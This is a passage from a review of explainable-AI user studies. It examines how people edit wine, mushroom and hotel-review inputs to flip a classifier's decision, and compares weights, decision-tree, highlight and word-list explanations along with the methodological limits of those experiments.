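Later research has identified more things that people readily change. In the review *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) reports that people tend to alter exceptional events, events within someone's control, actions more than failures to act, the first cause in a causal chain, and the latest event in a series without causal links. Her explanation is that people change things when an alternative comes easily to mind.

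In one of her examples, a friend can win chocolates by solving a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. The friend picks one of two envelopes, gets a hard sum and fails. Asked how things could have gone differently, people tend to say that she could have picked the other envelope. More time would have helped too, but people would have to choose how many extra seconds to imagine, while there was only one other envelope. The envelope was also the only thing the friend controlled, so the example doesn't show whether people changed it for that reason or because it had only one alternative. When people instead had to complete "it happened because...", they mentioned the time limit and other things outside her control as often as her choice. Similarly, a participant might think that a wine is Type 1 because of vinegar taint and still move the alcohol slider.

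Some evidence suggests that the difference between continuous and categorical attributes matters for AI explanations. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 volunteers learn to predict whether an app would judge a person over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used three continuous attributes (units drunk, body weight and drinking time) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty). Participants understood explanations about the categorical attributes more readily.

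Warren and colleagues had predicted this from people's reluctance to change continuous quantities in imagination. A simpler account is that explanations using continuous features may just contain more to learn. "If her stomach had been full" gives the only alternative to an empty stomach, whereas "if she had weighed 80 kg instead of 75 kg" leaves the reader to work out what happens at 78 kg.

### How much of this carries over to sliders

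Participants in the wine task can't show this reluctance by refusing, because every attribute is continuous and they have to change one. Control doesn't help them choose which one either, because all the sliders move equally freely. Control probably would matter in a task like the drink-driving app, where people might be more willing to change the number of drinks than a person's weight.

People moving a slider may have the same difficulty settling on a value. If no value seems obvious, they may look for one that stands out, such as the end of the track, a round number, or a threshold they have seen in an explanation. A threshold makes a continuous quantity more like a choice between two options, since the value is either above it or below it. This is a guess based on the psychology, and the studies of imagined accidents and sums don't test it.

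Participants might also prefer normal values, and so move an attribute with an unusually high or low bar back to the middle. For the example wine, this works with alcohol, because a value of 10.65 gives a score of 0.1, but moving vinegar taint or sulphates to the middle of its range leaves the wine in Type 1. The approach is unreliable because ordinary values don't necessarily change the classifier's decision.

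People who aim for a typical value should move the slider to about the same place wherever the class boundary lies. Take the example wine and a second one that differs only in having 0.7 g/L of sulphates. By the explainer's arithmetic, the class changes above 10.6% alcohol for the first wine and above 10.2% for the second. A participant who makes minimal edits would stop just past each boundary, while one who thinks of Type 2 wines as having about 11.5% alcohol would drag both sliders to 11.5%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report how far participants moved the sliders on average, which can't distinguish these two habits, but the recorded slider positions could.

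## How people decide which attribute to change and by how much

Think-aloud sessions with 24 students showed how people arrived at their final slider positions, which the positions alone don't show. From these sessions, Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified five ways of editing a case. Two depend on the weights explanation, two depend on the rules explanation, and the fifth works with either.

### The think-aloud study

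The students were undergraduates in various subjects at a local university, with an average age of 22. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the wine task or to a second task, in which a neural network classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous using features such as height and width. As in the wine task, the screens labelled the classes only as Type 1 and Type 2.

Every student worked with both kinds of explanation, in random order. With each kind, they predicted the classifier's decision for ten cases and learned the right answer each time. They then edited ten cases without learning whether their edits worked. They edited each case twice, first from memory and then with the explanation on the screen, so the researchers could hear which ways of reasoning depended on seeing it. The edits from memory didn't test memory much, though, because from the second case onwards the students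 had seen the same explanation only moments earlier.

Two of the researchers coded the transcripts. They started with labels in the students' own words, such as "changing the bottom attribute", then grouped related labels into strategies and merged similar strategies. The third researcher then reviewed the list. The paper illustrates each strategy with quotations but doesn't report how many students used it.

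It also leaves out how well the students did, because the experimenters partly guided them. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), an earlier study with a similar table of factors and values, leaves out the results of its think-aloud sessions for the same reason. Some evidence supports this caution. A meta-analysis of 94 studies, described in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), found that people perform about the same when they only voice their thoughts but better when they have to explain them. The wine and mushroom students had to say how they interpreted the explanations and what confused them, which is closer to explaining, so some of them may have reasoned more carefully than they would have alone.

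However, each student gave 80 answers, and the researchers paid them for 30 minutes. If the sessions took that long, the students had about 22 seconds per answer, including time for the tutorials, and that pace would have encouraged shortcuts.

### Inverse calculation

Some students treated the weights explanation as a formula and worked backwards from the total. They picked the attribute with the largest factor, ignoring its sign, and divided the total score by that factor to find out how far to move the slider. With S for the score and w for the factor, the change is

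Δ = −S / w, plus a margin in the same direction

This is the formula for the smallest edit to a given attribute, with a margin added. (The version printed in the paper always gives the margin the same sign, so some edits would stop short of the boundary. The version here follows the paper's description, in which edits go past it.)

For the example wine, this means lowering vinegar taint to just under 0.48 g/L. With a margin of 0.01, the new value is 0.47 and the score is 0.1. This edit covers 30% of the slider, more than an edit to alcohol would have, so changing the attribute with the largest factor doesn't always give the smallest edit. To find the smallest edit, a student would have to do the division for all three attributes and compare the results as shares of their sliders. None of the five strategies includes this comparison.

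When the researchers turned the strategy into a formula for simulated users, they left the choice of attribute partly to chance:

P(attribute) = |w| / (sum of |w| over all attributes)

For the example wine, a simulated user would pick vinegar taint 50% of the time, sulphates 40% of the time, and alcohol, which allows the smallest edit, only 10% of the time.

One student wanted to make a mushroom's total negative by changing its height. The total had to fall by 290 and height had a factor of 90, so the student worked out the change as "3 point something" and suggested lowering height by 4. Rounding up puts the total 70 below zero, though the student may not have intended that margin.

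Inverse calculation always flips the explainer's decision if the arithmetic is right and the slider's range is wide enough. The range is too narrow for the wine with a score of −4.85, which no change in vinegar taint can flip, so the student has to notice the problem and start again with alcohol. One student had a similar problem after moving alcohol to its minimum to get a wine into Type 1, and then realised that "the factor size is too low".

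If the explanation shows the total, a student only has to do one division. Without the explanation, the student first has to remember all the factors and the constant and work out the total. With three factors, this adds three multiplications and three additions. With six, the student does 13 calculations, including the division, which would take 26 seconds at the two seconds per calculation that the researchers assume.

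No student successfully used inverse calculation from memory. The student who had divided 290 by 90 wondered whether to work out the total and decided, "I will probably not calculate everything". He said during the prediction trials that he could remember all the factors, so his difficulty seems to have been the arithmetic.

Memory is probably a problem for other people too. In the main experiment of Bo and colleagues, 160 online participants estimated the house prices that an AI would predict. Among those whose explanation used one set of factors for all houses, as in the wine study, the average error was $145,100 with the explanation on the screen and $270,100 without it. The average house price was $589,800. When the explanation was absent, the screen still did the multiplication for any factors that participants typed in, so arithmetic alone can't account for the difference.

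### Inverse feature attribution

Other students avoided the numbers and relied on the black bars next to the values. They had an impression of which type each attribute pushed a case towards, and how strongly. They used this to judge how far the case leaned towards its current type, then moved one slider until they thought the type would change. One student, who thought of a mushroom's width as "a big positive factor", planned to change it until the prediction flipped, but had to imagine when that would happen because the screen gave no feedback on edits.

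The researchers use the same formula as for inverse calculation, but replace the factors w with mental weights ω:

Δ = −(sum of ω × value over all attributes) / (ω of the chosen attribute), plus a margin

The model draws each mental weight at random from a normal distribution because a person's impression of a factor isn't a fixed number. The distribution's mean starts at +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the real factor, and its standard deviation starts at 1. Feedback from the prediction trials then adjusts the mean and reduces the standard deviation.

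Suppose a student treats the three wine attributes as equally strong and reads each bar by its distance from the middle of the slider. The example wine's alcohol is 24% of the slider's length below the middle, its sulphates are 21% below, and its vinegar taint is 17% above. All three distances count towards Type 1 and add up to 62%. To offset this with alcohol alone, the student raises it by 62% of the slider's length, to an alcohol content of about 11.7%. The explainer's score rises to about 2.2 and the edit works, but it is almost three times as large as necessary.

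The same impression can also produce an edit that is too small. A wine with 11.5% alcohol, 0.5 g/L of vinegar taint and 0.7 g/L of sulphates has a score of 3.6, which makes it Type 2. The student would lower alcohol to about 10.3%, where the bars seem to balance, but the explainer's class changes only at 9.7%. Because of the constant and the unequal factors, a wine with all three attributes in the middle of their ranges has a score of about 1.4, but the student has assumed that such a wine is on the boundary.

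This strategy never guarantees a flip, even in the explainer's output. The student has to change the attribute in the right direction, and by enough to make up for any error in judging the distance. But the strategy requires no explicit arithmetic, and the student has to remember only the signs and rough strengths of a few factors, so the students could keep using it when the explanation was hidden.

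People seem to reason this way even when they aren't editing. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions from five attributes. Without an explanation, some students recalled which way each attribute pushed the decision and weighed the attributes against each other. Students also tended to concentrate on a few attributes that seemed important. Someone who does this while editing may overlook the attribute that would allow a small edit.

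### Crossing the root threshold

A decision tree has thresholds instead of factors, so the rules explanation calls for different strategies. Here is an invented tree for the same three attributes:

- If alcohol is below 10.5%, the tree tests vinegar taint. A value below 0.4 g/L gives Type 2, and any other value gives Type 1.
- If alcohol is 10.5% or more, the tree tests sulphates. A value below 0.55 g/L gives Type 1, and any other value gives Type 2.

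The test at the top, here the one for alcohol, is the root. The example wine has 10% alcohol and 0.6 g/L of vinegar taint, so the tree puts it in Type 1.

Some students always changed the attribute at the root and moved it to the other side of its threshold. With x for the current value and τ for the threshold, the change is

Δ = τ − x, plus a margin in the same direction

For the example wine, this means raising alcohol from 10% to 10.5%, or 19% of the slider. The tree then tests sulphates instead of vinegar taint. The wine has 0.6 g/L, above the 0.55 threshold, so it becomes Type 2. If it had 0.52 g/L, it would still be Type 1 after the same edit, but by a different branch of the tree.

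The weights explainer and the tree classify the edited wine differently. At 10.5% alcohol, the weights explainer still gives the example wine a score of −0.2, which means Type 1. If both explained the same neural network, one of them would be wrong about the edited wine.

Crossing the root flips the tree only if the wine's other values lead to the target class on the new side. How often they do depends on where the wine starts. If the values of all three attributes were spread evenly over their sliders and unrelated to each other, the invented tree would give these results:

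| Wine before the edit | Alcohol moves | The tree flips if | Share of such wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, alcohol below 10.5 | up | sulphates are 0.55 or more | 86% |
| Type 2, alcohol below 10.5 | up | sulphates are below 0.55 | 14% |
| Type 1, alcohol 10.5 or more | down | vinegar taint is below 0.4 | 21% |
| Type 2, alcohol 10.5 or more | down | vinegar taint is 0.4 or more | 79% |

A student who crosses the root without looking further would therefore do well with some wines and badly with others.

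The strategy is attractive because it requires very little memory and almost no arithmetic. The student needs to know one attribute and one number, and can tell from the attribute's current value whether to raise or lower it. One student liked changing the same attribute every time instead of following the branches, and could still do so with the explanation hidden, having "remembered the threshold value and just hovered around" it.

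### Crossing a leaf threshold

Other students followed the case's path down the tree to the last test and changed the attribute it tested. Crossing that test's threshold usually leads to the neighbouring leaf, an end point of the tree that gives the class. One student followed the path to the test for sulphates and lowered the value below 0.5, expecting the class to be Type 1. The formula is the same as for the root, with the last test's threshold as τ.

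For the example wine, the last test is for vinegar taint. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.39 g/L flips the tree's decision, whether sulphates are 0.6 or 0.52, because the tree doesn't test sulphates when alcohol is below 10.5%. But this edit moves the slider by 48% of its range, compared with 19% for alcohol. For a wine that started with 0.42 g/L of vinegar taint, the leaf edit would be smaller, at 7%. A student who always edits at the root or always at the leaf will miss the smaller edit in some cases.

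*EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay people use different forms of explanation, provides independent evidence for this strategy. Its participants also used decision trees to reason about alternatives, checking neighbouring branches to see where other values would lead. However, several had trouble with a tree that had only two attributes and two layers, and one called it "a little bit complicated".

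An edit that crosses the last threshold on a path always flips the tree's decision if that test separates two leaves of different classes and the edit doesn't cross another threshold for the same attribute. The second condition matters in larger trees. One student recalled a path in the study's wine tree that compared alcohol with 11, then tested vinegar taint, and then compared alcohol with 9.8. Raising alcohol from 9.7% to 10% crosses only the last threshold, but raising it to 11.5% also crosses the first and sends the wine into the other half of the tree, where its class depends on different tests.

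The strategy can also fail if the other side of the last test leads to a further test. This was the case at one point in the study's mushroom tree. A simple example is a tree discussed by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, which predicts whether someone will read or skip a post:

- The person skips long posts.
- They read short posts that start a new thread.
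- They read short follow-up posts if they know the author, and skip them otherwise.

For example, the tree predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author that starts a new thread. The last test on the post's path is whether the thread is new. Making the post a follow-up doesn't flip the prediction, because the tree then tests the author, who is known. The only single change that flips it is making the post long, because length is the attribute tested at the root.

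Izza and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of attributes that can change the prediction if their values vary while all other attributes stay the same. Minimal means that the set no longer works if any attribute is left out. In a decision tree, we can find these sets by taking each path to the other class and listing the attributes whose current values don't fit it. Changing a single attribute can flip the tree's prediction only if one of these lists contains exactly one attribute.

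The invented wine tree has two paths to Type 2. The example wine fails only on vinegar taint on one path and only on alcohol on the other, so changing either attribute can work. If the wine had 0.52 g/L of sulphates, it would fail on both alcohol and sulphates on the second path, and vinegar taint would be the only attribute that could change the result by itself. None of the students described looking for paths blocked by a single attribute. That would require checking every path, whereas crossing a root or leaf threshold requires following at most one.

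Without the explanation, crossing a leaf threshold takes more memory than crossing the root, because the student has to remember the attribute and threshold at every step of the path. In the prediction trials, one student sometimes couldn't recall which attribute came next, and another compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Similarly, a student editing the example wine who remembers the vinegar threshold as 0.45 instead of 0.4 might set the value to 0.44, and the wine would stay in Type 1.

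The students still tried to cross leaf thresholds when they couldn't see the explanation, but some stopped too early because they couldn't remember the lower part of the tree. A student who remembers only the root can only cross the root's threshold. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' model of users combines the two strategies. Each simulated user has a preferred depth in the tree and usually edits at or near it, but has to stop higher up if it doesn't remember the path that far down.

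### Repeating an earlier change

Students sometimes reused a change from an earlier case. One went back to "the previous strategy of increasing the alcohol value", and another changed sulphates the same way as last time. The researchers call this the availability heuristic, the psychological term for relying on whatever comes to mind most easily.

In their model, a simulated user stores each recent change in memory together with the class it was meant to produce. When that class is the target again, the user may recall the change and repeat it. How easily it comes to mind depends on how often and how recently the user has made it:

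activation = ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses)

Here t is the time since each use, and the model also adds random noise. A change made once, 30 seconds ago, has an activation of −1.70. A change made three times, 60, 90 and 120 seconds ago, has an activation of −1.12, so the user is more likely to repeat this habitual change than the most recent one.

Under a weighted sum, raising alcohol by 0.7 always adds 1.4 to the score. If the slider has room, repeating this change flips every Type 1 wine with a score above −1.4, including the example wine, and no other Type 1 wine. For a Type 2 wine, the student would have to lower alcohol instead. With the invented tree, raising alcohol by 0.7 crosses the root threshold only for wines with at least 9.8% alcohol, and even then, whether the class changes depends on sulphates.

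The students' remarks don't make clear whether they repeated the size of the change or the final value. The difference matters because adding 0.7 to the alcohol of the wine that scores −4.85 raises its score to only −3.45, which doesn't flip it, while setting alcohol to 12% flips that wine and every other Type 1 wine under the weights explainer.

A student who repeats a change doesn't need to do arithmetic or remember the explanation, so it makes no difference whether the explanation is on the screen. Repeating a change was the least successful strategy in the researchers' simulations.

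When predicting decisions, some students in *CoAX* also recalled an earlier case with similar values and gave the same answer. An editor could similarly remember a Type 2 wine that resembles the current one except in alcohol, and copy its alcohol value. This would require neither factors nor thresholds, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't list it among the editing strategies. One likely reason is that students would have to remember a wine that closely matched the current one on the other five attributes, and they had seen at most a few dozen wines.

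## How weights and rules change people's edits

The think-aloud sessions showed how people choose an edit. To measure how often people's edits work, Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 340 people, who worked without an experimenter's help.

### The experiment

Each participant worked with either wines or mushrooms, both described by six attributes. The neural network for mushrooms was 78.2% accurate, lower than the one for wines. One group saw a weights explanation, another saw a rules explanation, and a third, mixed group saw one of the two, chosen at random on each trial. Because the mixed group never saw both explanations for the same case, its results can't show whether weights and rules work better together.

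The researchers also varied how complex the explanations were. Simple ones had three nonzero factors or a tree two levels deep, and complex ones had six factors or a tree three levels deep. Three kinds of explanation, two levels of complexity and two datasets made 12 combinations. The researchers wanted at least 20 people in each and averaged 28.

Each participant made 40 predictions with feedback and then 40 edits without feedback, and only some trials showed the explanation. The network put half of the cases in each class. The study took 51 minutes on average, and participants received £7.

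These are the main results for the weights and rules groups. The paper gives exact averages only for the comparisons it singles out and plots the rest in charts, hence the gaps:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation hidden | – | 63.9% |
| Predicting wines, explanation visible | – | 74.8% |
| Predicting wines, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
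| Editing wines | 43.6% | 26.8% |

### What people had learned before they edited

Hiding the rules lowered prediction accuracy by 14.8 percentage points for mushrooms and 10.9 for wines. In the weights and mixed groups, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people can absorb weights but find a decision tree harder to remember than to read.

This seems right for wines, since people in the weights group still predicted 72.3% of decisions correctly from memory. For mushrooms, the weights group may have lost little when the explanation disappeared because it had helped them little while they could see it. They scored only 65.6% with the explanation on the screen, about as well as the rules group did from memory.

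A rough calculation shows how closely people followed what was on the screen. The explainer agreed with the network on 90% of cases. If a participant gives the explainer's answer with probability q, and does so equally often whether or not the explainer is right, their accuracy is

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8 × q

An accuracy of 78.7% then means that participants gave the tree's answer for about 86% of mushrooms (q), and 65.6% means that they gave the weighted sum's answer for only about 70%. Reading a tree takes two or three comparisons, while calculating the weighted sum takes up to six multiplications and an addition.

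An earlier experiment also found that people handle decision trees better. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had people work out a model's output for one input, then for the same input with one value slightly changed. Each person did this for a decision tree, a weighted sum and a small neural network. Among the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried, 77% gave the right answer about the changed input with the tree, 62% with the weighted sum and 54% with the network. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

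In that experiment, though, the tree was the model people had to predict, not an approximation of it, so anyone who read it correctly got the right answer. Participants also judged a change the researchers had made instead of making one themselves.

### How the edits turned out

On wines, the weights group did clearly better at editing than the rules group, succeeding in 43.6% of edits, or about 17 of 40, against about 11 of 40. On mushrooms, the rules group had an advantage in predicting with the explanation visible, but the researchers found no significant difference in editing between any of the groups.

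The researchers think that people in the rules group made smaller changes because they were recalling exact thresholds and choosing their changes to match.

Complexity had no significant effect on either task, but the complex tree was only one level deeper than the simple one, so larger explanations could still make editing harder. Slack and colleagues tested trees that varied much more in the number of steps they required, and found that accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. They saw no clear trend for weighted sums, which varied less in length. The difference between three and six factors is bigger than the difference between two and three tree levels, but people may have concentrated on a few attributes anyway, as the tutorial suggested.

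### Why a stated threshold can lead to worse edits

A tree gives people an exact value to cross, which sounds like the ideal information for someone who has to make a small edit. But the classifier's boundary may lie elsewhere, and the invented explainers from the earlier sections can show why this is a particular problem for trees. Suppose that the network behaves exactly like the weighted sum, and that participants see the tree with a threshold of 10.5% alcohol at its root. Consider wines with 10% alcohol, 0.6 g/L of vinegar taint, and between 0.55 and 0.75 g/L of sulphates. Both models put all these wines in Type 1. According to the tree, raising alcohol to 10.5% makes every one of them Type 2. But the weighted sum reaches zero when

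alcohol = 13 − 4 × sulphates

This is 10.2% for a wine with 0.7 g/L of sulphates and 10.6% for one with 0.6 g/L. If the wines' sulphate values are spread evenly, participants who all move the slider to the same place get these results:

| Alcohol after the edit | Edits that flip the tree | Edits that flip the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10.51% | all | 64% |
| 10.7% | all | 88% |
| 10.8% | all | all |

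Someone who follows the instruction to change a wine "just enough" fails on more than a third of these wines, even though the tree and the network agreed on all of them before the edit. Someone who overshoots by 0.3 percentage points never fails. The tree applies the same alcohol threshold to every wine that reaches that test, but the network can require more alcohol when a wine has less sulphate.

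In the study, the weighted sum was an approximation too. It was probably more accurate near the boundary for wines than for mushrooms, since the researchers describe the mushroom data as more nonlinear. They suggest that a decision tree suits the mushroom data well, and that this may have cancelled the tree's usual disadvantage in editing.

The researchers' simulated users, which imitate the participants' choices, give some support to this account. With the explanation visible, simulated users who crossed a threshold flipped the tree's decision for 61.3% of wines but the network's for only 33.2%. Those who calculated with the weights flipped the weighted sum's decision for 57.0% of wines and the network's for 47.3%. People with rules may therefore have been at least as good at flipping their own explainer as people with weights, but most of their edits may have failed on the network because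 it disagreed with the tree. For mushrooms, both strategies' success rates were about 20 percentage points lower on the network than on the explainer, which fits the finding that the real groups didn't differ. Running the participants' own edits through the explainers would test this more directly, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

The vagueness of the weights explanation might seem to be an advantage in itself, since people who can't work out exactly where to stop will often go too far. But they will also often stop too early. The earlier model of margins can include this. As before, the gap between the believed boundary and the real one has a standard deviation of s, and m is the margin the person aims for. If the person's aim also varies, with a standard deviation of n, the probability of a flip becomes

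Φ(m / √(s² + n²))

With a margin of zero, the chance of success is 50%, however vague the person is. If s is 0.3 percentage points of alcohol, a precise participant who aims 0.05 past the boundary succeeds 57% of the time. A vague participant with n = 0.4 who aims 0.6 past it succeeds 88% of the time, but would succeed 98% of the time with the same margin and n = 0. Vagueness therefore only helps if it makes people choose a larger margin. The weights group made larger changes, which suggests that vagueness may have had this effect.

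Stopping too close to the threshold can't fully explain the rules group's results, because their success rate of 26.8% is well below 50%. Some participants must have picked an attribute that couldn't flip the decision, moved it the wrong way, or crossed a threshold into a branch that led back to the same class. Wines already near the threshold lower the success rate further, because edits with a small margin fail most often on them.

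Forgetting the tree seems a less likely cause. If it were the main one, people should have done better at editing when the tree was on the screen, as they did at predicting. The paper reports no such difference for editing, and the researchers write that memory limits didn't affect it.

Participants probably didn't assume that the tree was always right either, since the screening questions tested whether they had understood the tutorial's warning that it could be wrong. But a person who knows that a threshold may be wrong still doesn't know in which direction or by how much. Telling people to go clearly past the threshold might have helped the rules group, though the study didn't try this.

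### What the comparison leaves open

All participants had seen an explanation many times before making their first edit. The experiment therefore compares one kind of explanation with another, and seeing an explanation while editing with remembering one. It has no comparison group that never saw an explanation.

This makes the 17-point gap on wines hard to interpret. If people who had never seen an explanation could flip 27% of wines, the weights would have helped and the rules would have made no difference. If they could flip 44%, the rules would have done harm and the weights would have made no difference. A designer deciding whether to show people a decision tree would need to know which is closer to the truth.

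*CoAX*, by the same team (Bin Rawshan and colleagues), tested only predictions but did include a group without explanations. On wines, that group was 61.3% accurate. Another group learned from explanations that showed how strongly each attribute had pushed the AI towards one type or the other. Their accuracy was 83.8% with the explanations visible but only 66.7% without them, which wasn't significantly better than never having had an explanation.

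By comparison, the rules group in the larger study predicted 63.9% of wines correctly from memory. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because *CoAX* used five attributes, a different network and fewer practice cases. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the tree taught the group hardly anything they couldn't have learned from feedback alone, and it can't settle the question for editing.

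As in the think-aloud sessions, the comparison between visible and hidden explanations is limited because participants who edited from memory had usually seen the explanation a few minutes earlier. Someone who had seen it once, weeks earlier, might do much worse.

Another limit is the strict cut-off for statistical significance. The researchers used a model that allows for differences in participants' overall performance and for gradual changes over the trials, and they reported differences between pairs of averages only if p was below .005, a tenth of the usual cut-off. This precaution is sensible because, with three groups and two conditions, there are 15 possible pairs for each task and dataset, or 60 in total. If none of the differences were real, a cut-off of .05 would produce about three significant results by chance, compared with 0.3 for .005.

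The price is that moderate differences may go unmentioned. If the participants were evenly divided, about 57 people edited mushrooms with each kind of explanation. Suppose that their success rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be

20 × √(2/57) ≈ 3.75 points

A difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 10.5 points, to get p below .005. If the researchers applied the same cut-off to the mushroom edits, they would have missed a true difference of 10 points about half the time. The lack of a significant difference on mushrooms is therefore weak evidence that weights and rules work equally well there. The evidence for a gap on wines is stronger, with p below .001.

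Participants also always did the editing task second, so that they would understand the classifier before trying to change its decisions. The researchers acknowledge that this order may have affected the results. Before editing, people had practised on 40 cases, which should have helped, but they had also spent much of an hour on a repetitive task. The statistical model can't separate these effects from the difficulty of editing itself. The order is less of a problem for the comparison between weights and rules because both groups followed it, though working through factors may tire people more than following a tree.

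### From screened participants to other lay users

The researchers turned away 300 people who failed the comprehension questions, leaving 340 participants, or 53% of those who took the test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 67% in *CoAX* and cite two other studies that kept 71% and 76%.

The questions weren't difficult. People had to say, for example, whether the black bars show how large a value is or how influential, whether the factors vary from case to case, and whether the tree should be read from the bottom. It makes sense to exclude people who get these wrong when studying how people reason with an explanation they understand. But a bank or hospital that showed the same table to its customers or patients couldn't exclude anyone.

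How much this matters depends on what the excluded people would have done. Suppose that they would have edited equally badly with either explanation, because they understood neither. The difference of 16.8 points on wines would then apply to only 53% of the people, and the average difference among all 640 would be

0.53 × 16.8 ≈ 9 points

The difference could also be larger. Some people who misread the table might have understood a flowchart, or vice versa. The paper doesn't report whether people failed the questions about one explanation more often than those about the other. If they did, and if the groups answered different questions, the people left in the two groups may have differed in ability as well as in what they saw.

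Screening can change the mix of people in a sample as well as their average level of understanding. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, argue that attention checks and minimum scores tend to remove particular kinds of people, such as those who are less conscientious. Long, monotonous experiments may put off others before they sign up, such as people with many symptoms of ADHD. Both concerns apply here, since the welcome page said the study would take about 60 minutes and the main part had 80 similar trials. The 340 participants probably include few people who would give up on a tedious explanation after ten seconds, although such people are ordinary lay users too.

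Passing comprehension questions doesn't guarantee effort. In *CoAX*, 14.2% of the participants who passed the screening gave answers that looked most like random guessing. If the larger study had a similar share, its success rates would understate what an attentive person can do.

The sample also has the usual limits of online research. Of the 340 participants, 202 were women, and the median age was 36. The paper doesn't report where they lived or how much schooling they had. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) found that 81.3% of the 107 studies of AI explanations that gave such cultural information had tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies and found that 68.2% drew conclusions about people in general,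 or across all contexts, and that 88.2% didn't justify the number of participants.

The direction of the wine result may well hold for a wider public, because anyone can make the mistake of stopping just past a stated threshold. The success rates are much less likely to carry over, because the participants had passed a test on the display and practised on 40 cases with feedback. Someone who first sees an explanation next to a decision they want to change has had no such test or practice.

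## Editing text with highlighted words and live feedback

*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, an earlier experiment on text, included a group that edited without ever seeing an explanation, which the wine experiment lacked. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues recruited 173 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in its decision about whether each review was genuine or fake.

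People correctly judge whether a review is fake about 60% of the time, compared with almost 90% for the study's classifiers. The researchers chose the task partly because people do poorly at it, expecting participants to have few firm beliefs about which words indicate a fake review.

### Thirty reviews, three minutes each

Participants first guessed whether the classifier had labelled a review genuine or fake. They then saw its decision and confidence, and had three minutes to change the text. The prediction updated three seconds after their last keystroke, and the round ended early if the predicted class flipped. On average, participants made 7.5 edits per review, so each saw predictions for about 225 versions in the 90-minute session.

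Twenty of the reviews were for training and ten were tests, with one test after every two training reviews. During training, most groups saw highlighted words as an explanation. In the tests, the highlights disappeared but the live predictions stayed. Training and tests alternated because participants in an earlier study had found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time a separate test phase began.

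Edits had to keep the guest's experience of the hotel the same. Participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not add that the staff were unfriendly. The researchers threw out submissions that deleted half of the original words or rewrote almost everything, and checked the remaining edits by hand.

One of the two classifiers was a linear model, a weighted sum with one fixed coefficient per word. The other was BERT, an early neural language model from Google that reads words in context. For each classifier, one group of about 25 people got no explanation. A third group edited against the linear model with its actual coefficients shown as highlights. Four more groups edited against BERT, each with a different explanation:

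- LIME highlights, based on BERT's behaviour around that one review
- integrated gradients, which add up how BERT's output responds as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the actual review
- highlights from a linear imitation of BERT, trained on BERT's decisions about 13,700 other hotel reviews
- the same highlights plus a list of the imitation's 20 strongest words for each class

LIME and integrated gradients are local explanations, calculated separately for each review, while the model that imitates BERT is a global explanation. This model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the additional reviews.

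### What happened when the highlights disappeared

| Classifier and explanation | Flips in training | Flips at test | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 8.2% | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| Linear, coefficients | 36.7% | 16.0% | 54.5% |
| BERT, none | 15.0% | 12.4% | 57.1% |
| BERT, LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 56.6% |
| BERT, imitation's coefficients | 32.2% | 21.3% | 60.5% |
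| BERT, coefficients and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 55.7% |

During training, people who saw the linear model's coefficients flipped its decision more than four times as often as the group without explanations. Their lead shrank from 28.5 percentage points to one at test. The group without explanations did better at test than in training, so harder test reviews can't explain the drop.

The coefficients may still have taught people something, since this group lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points during the test, compared with 5.9 without explanations. But the evidence is weak, because Arora and colleagues report the difference as significant at the .05 level in their text but only at the .1 level in their table of estimates, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

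Other kinds of AI help can also have little lasting benefit. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved more maths problems while they had an AI assistant. After losing it, they solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had one.

On BERT, LIME didn't help people in training or at test. The confidence interval for its effect on test flips runs from −12.5 to 3.7 points, so a useful benefit is unlikely. Integrated gradients helped only while people could see them. Coefficients from the model imitating BERT clearly helped in training and may have helped at test, where the interval runs from −0.8 to 15.4 points.

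The word list made the biggest difference. People who had seen it flipped about three of the ten test reviews, while those without explanations flipped about one. The estimated gain was 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6.

No explanation improved people's guesses about the classifier's decision. People can flip a decision if they know a few words that move the prediction, but guessing it requires weighing the whole review. Editing scores alone may therefore not show how well people understand the classifier.

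### Why a word list may outlast highlights

Highlights mark only words in the review on the screen. In the study's sample review, they connect "My" and "family" with the fake class. Deleting those words may help with that review, but the next one may contain neither. To learn something general, a participant has to notice which words keep coming up and remember which class each belongs to. The list gives participants this information directly. It also includes words that aren't in the review, which participants can insert.

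People seem to have remembered the list after it was removed. In training, 17.1% of insertions contained a word from the list, compared with 18.2% at test. For deletions, the share fell only from 21.2% to 17.3%.

The linear model's coefficients are also global, but participants saw them only as highlighted words and flipped hardly any more test reviews than the group without explanations. A global explanation may therefore not be enough if people have to piece it together from examples.

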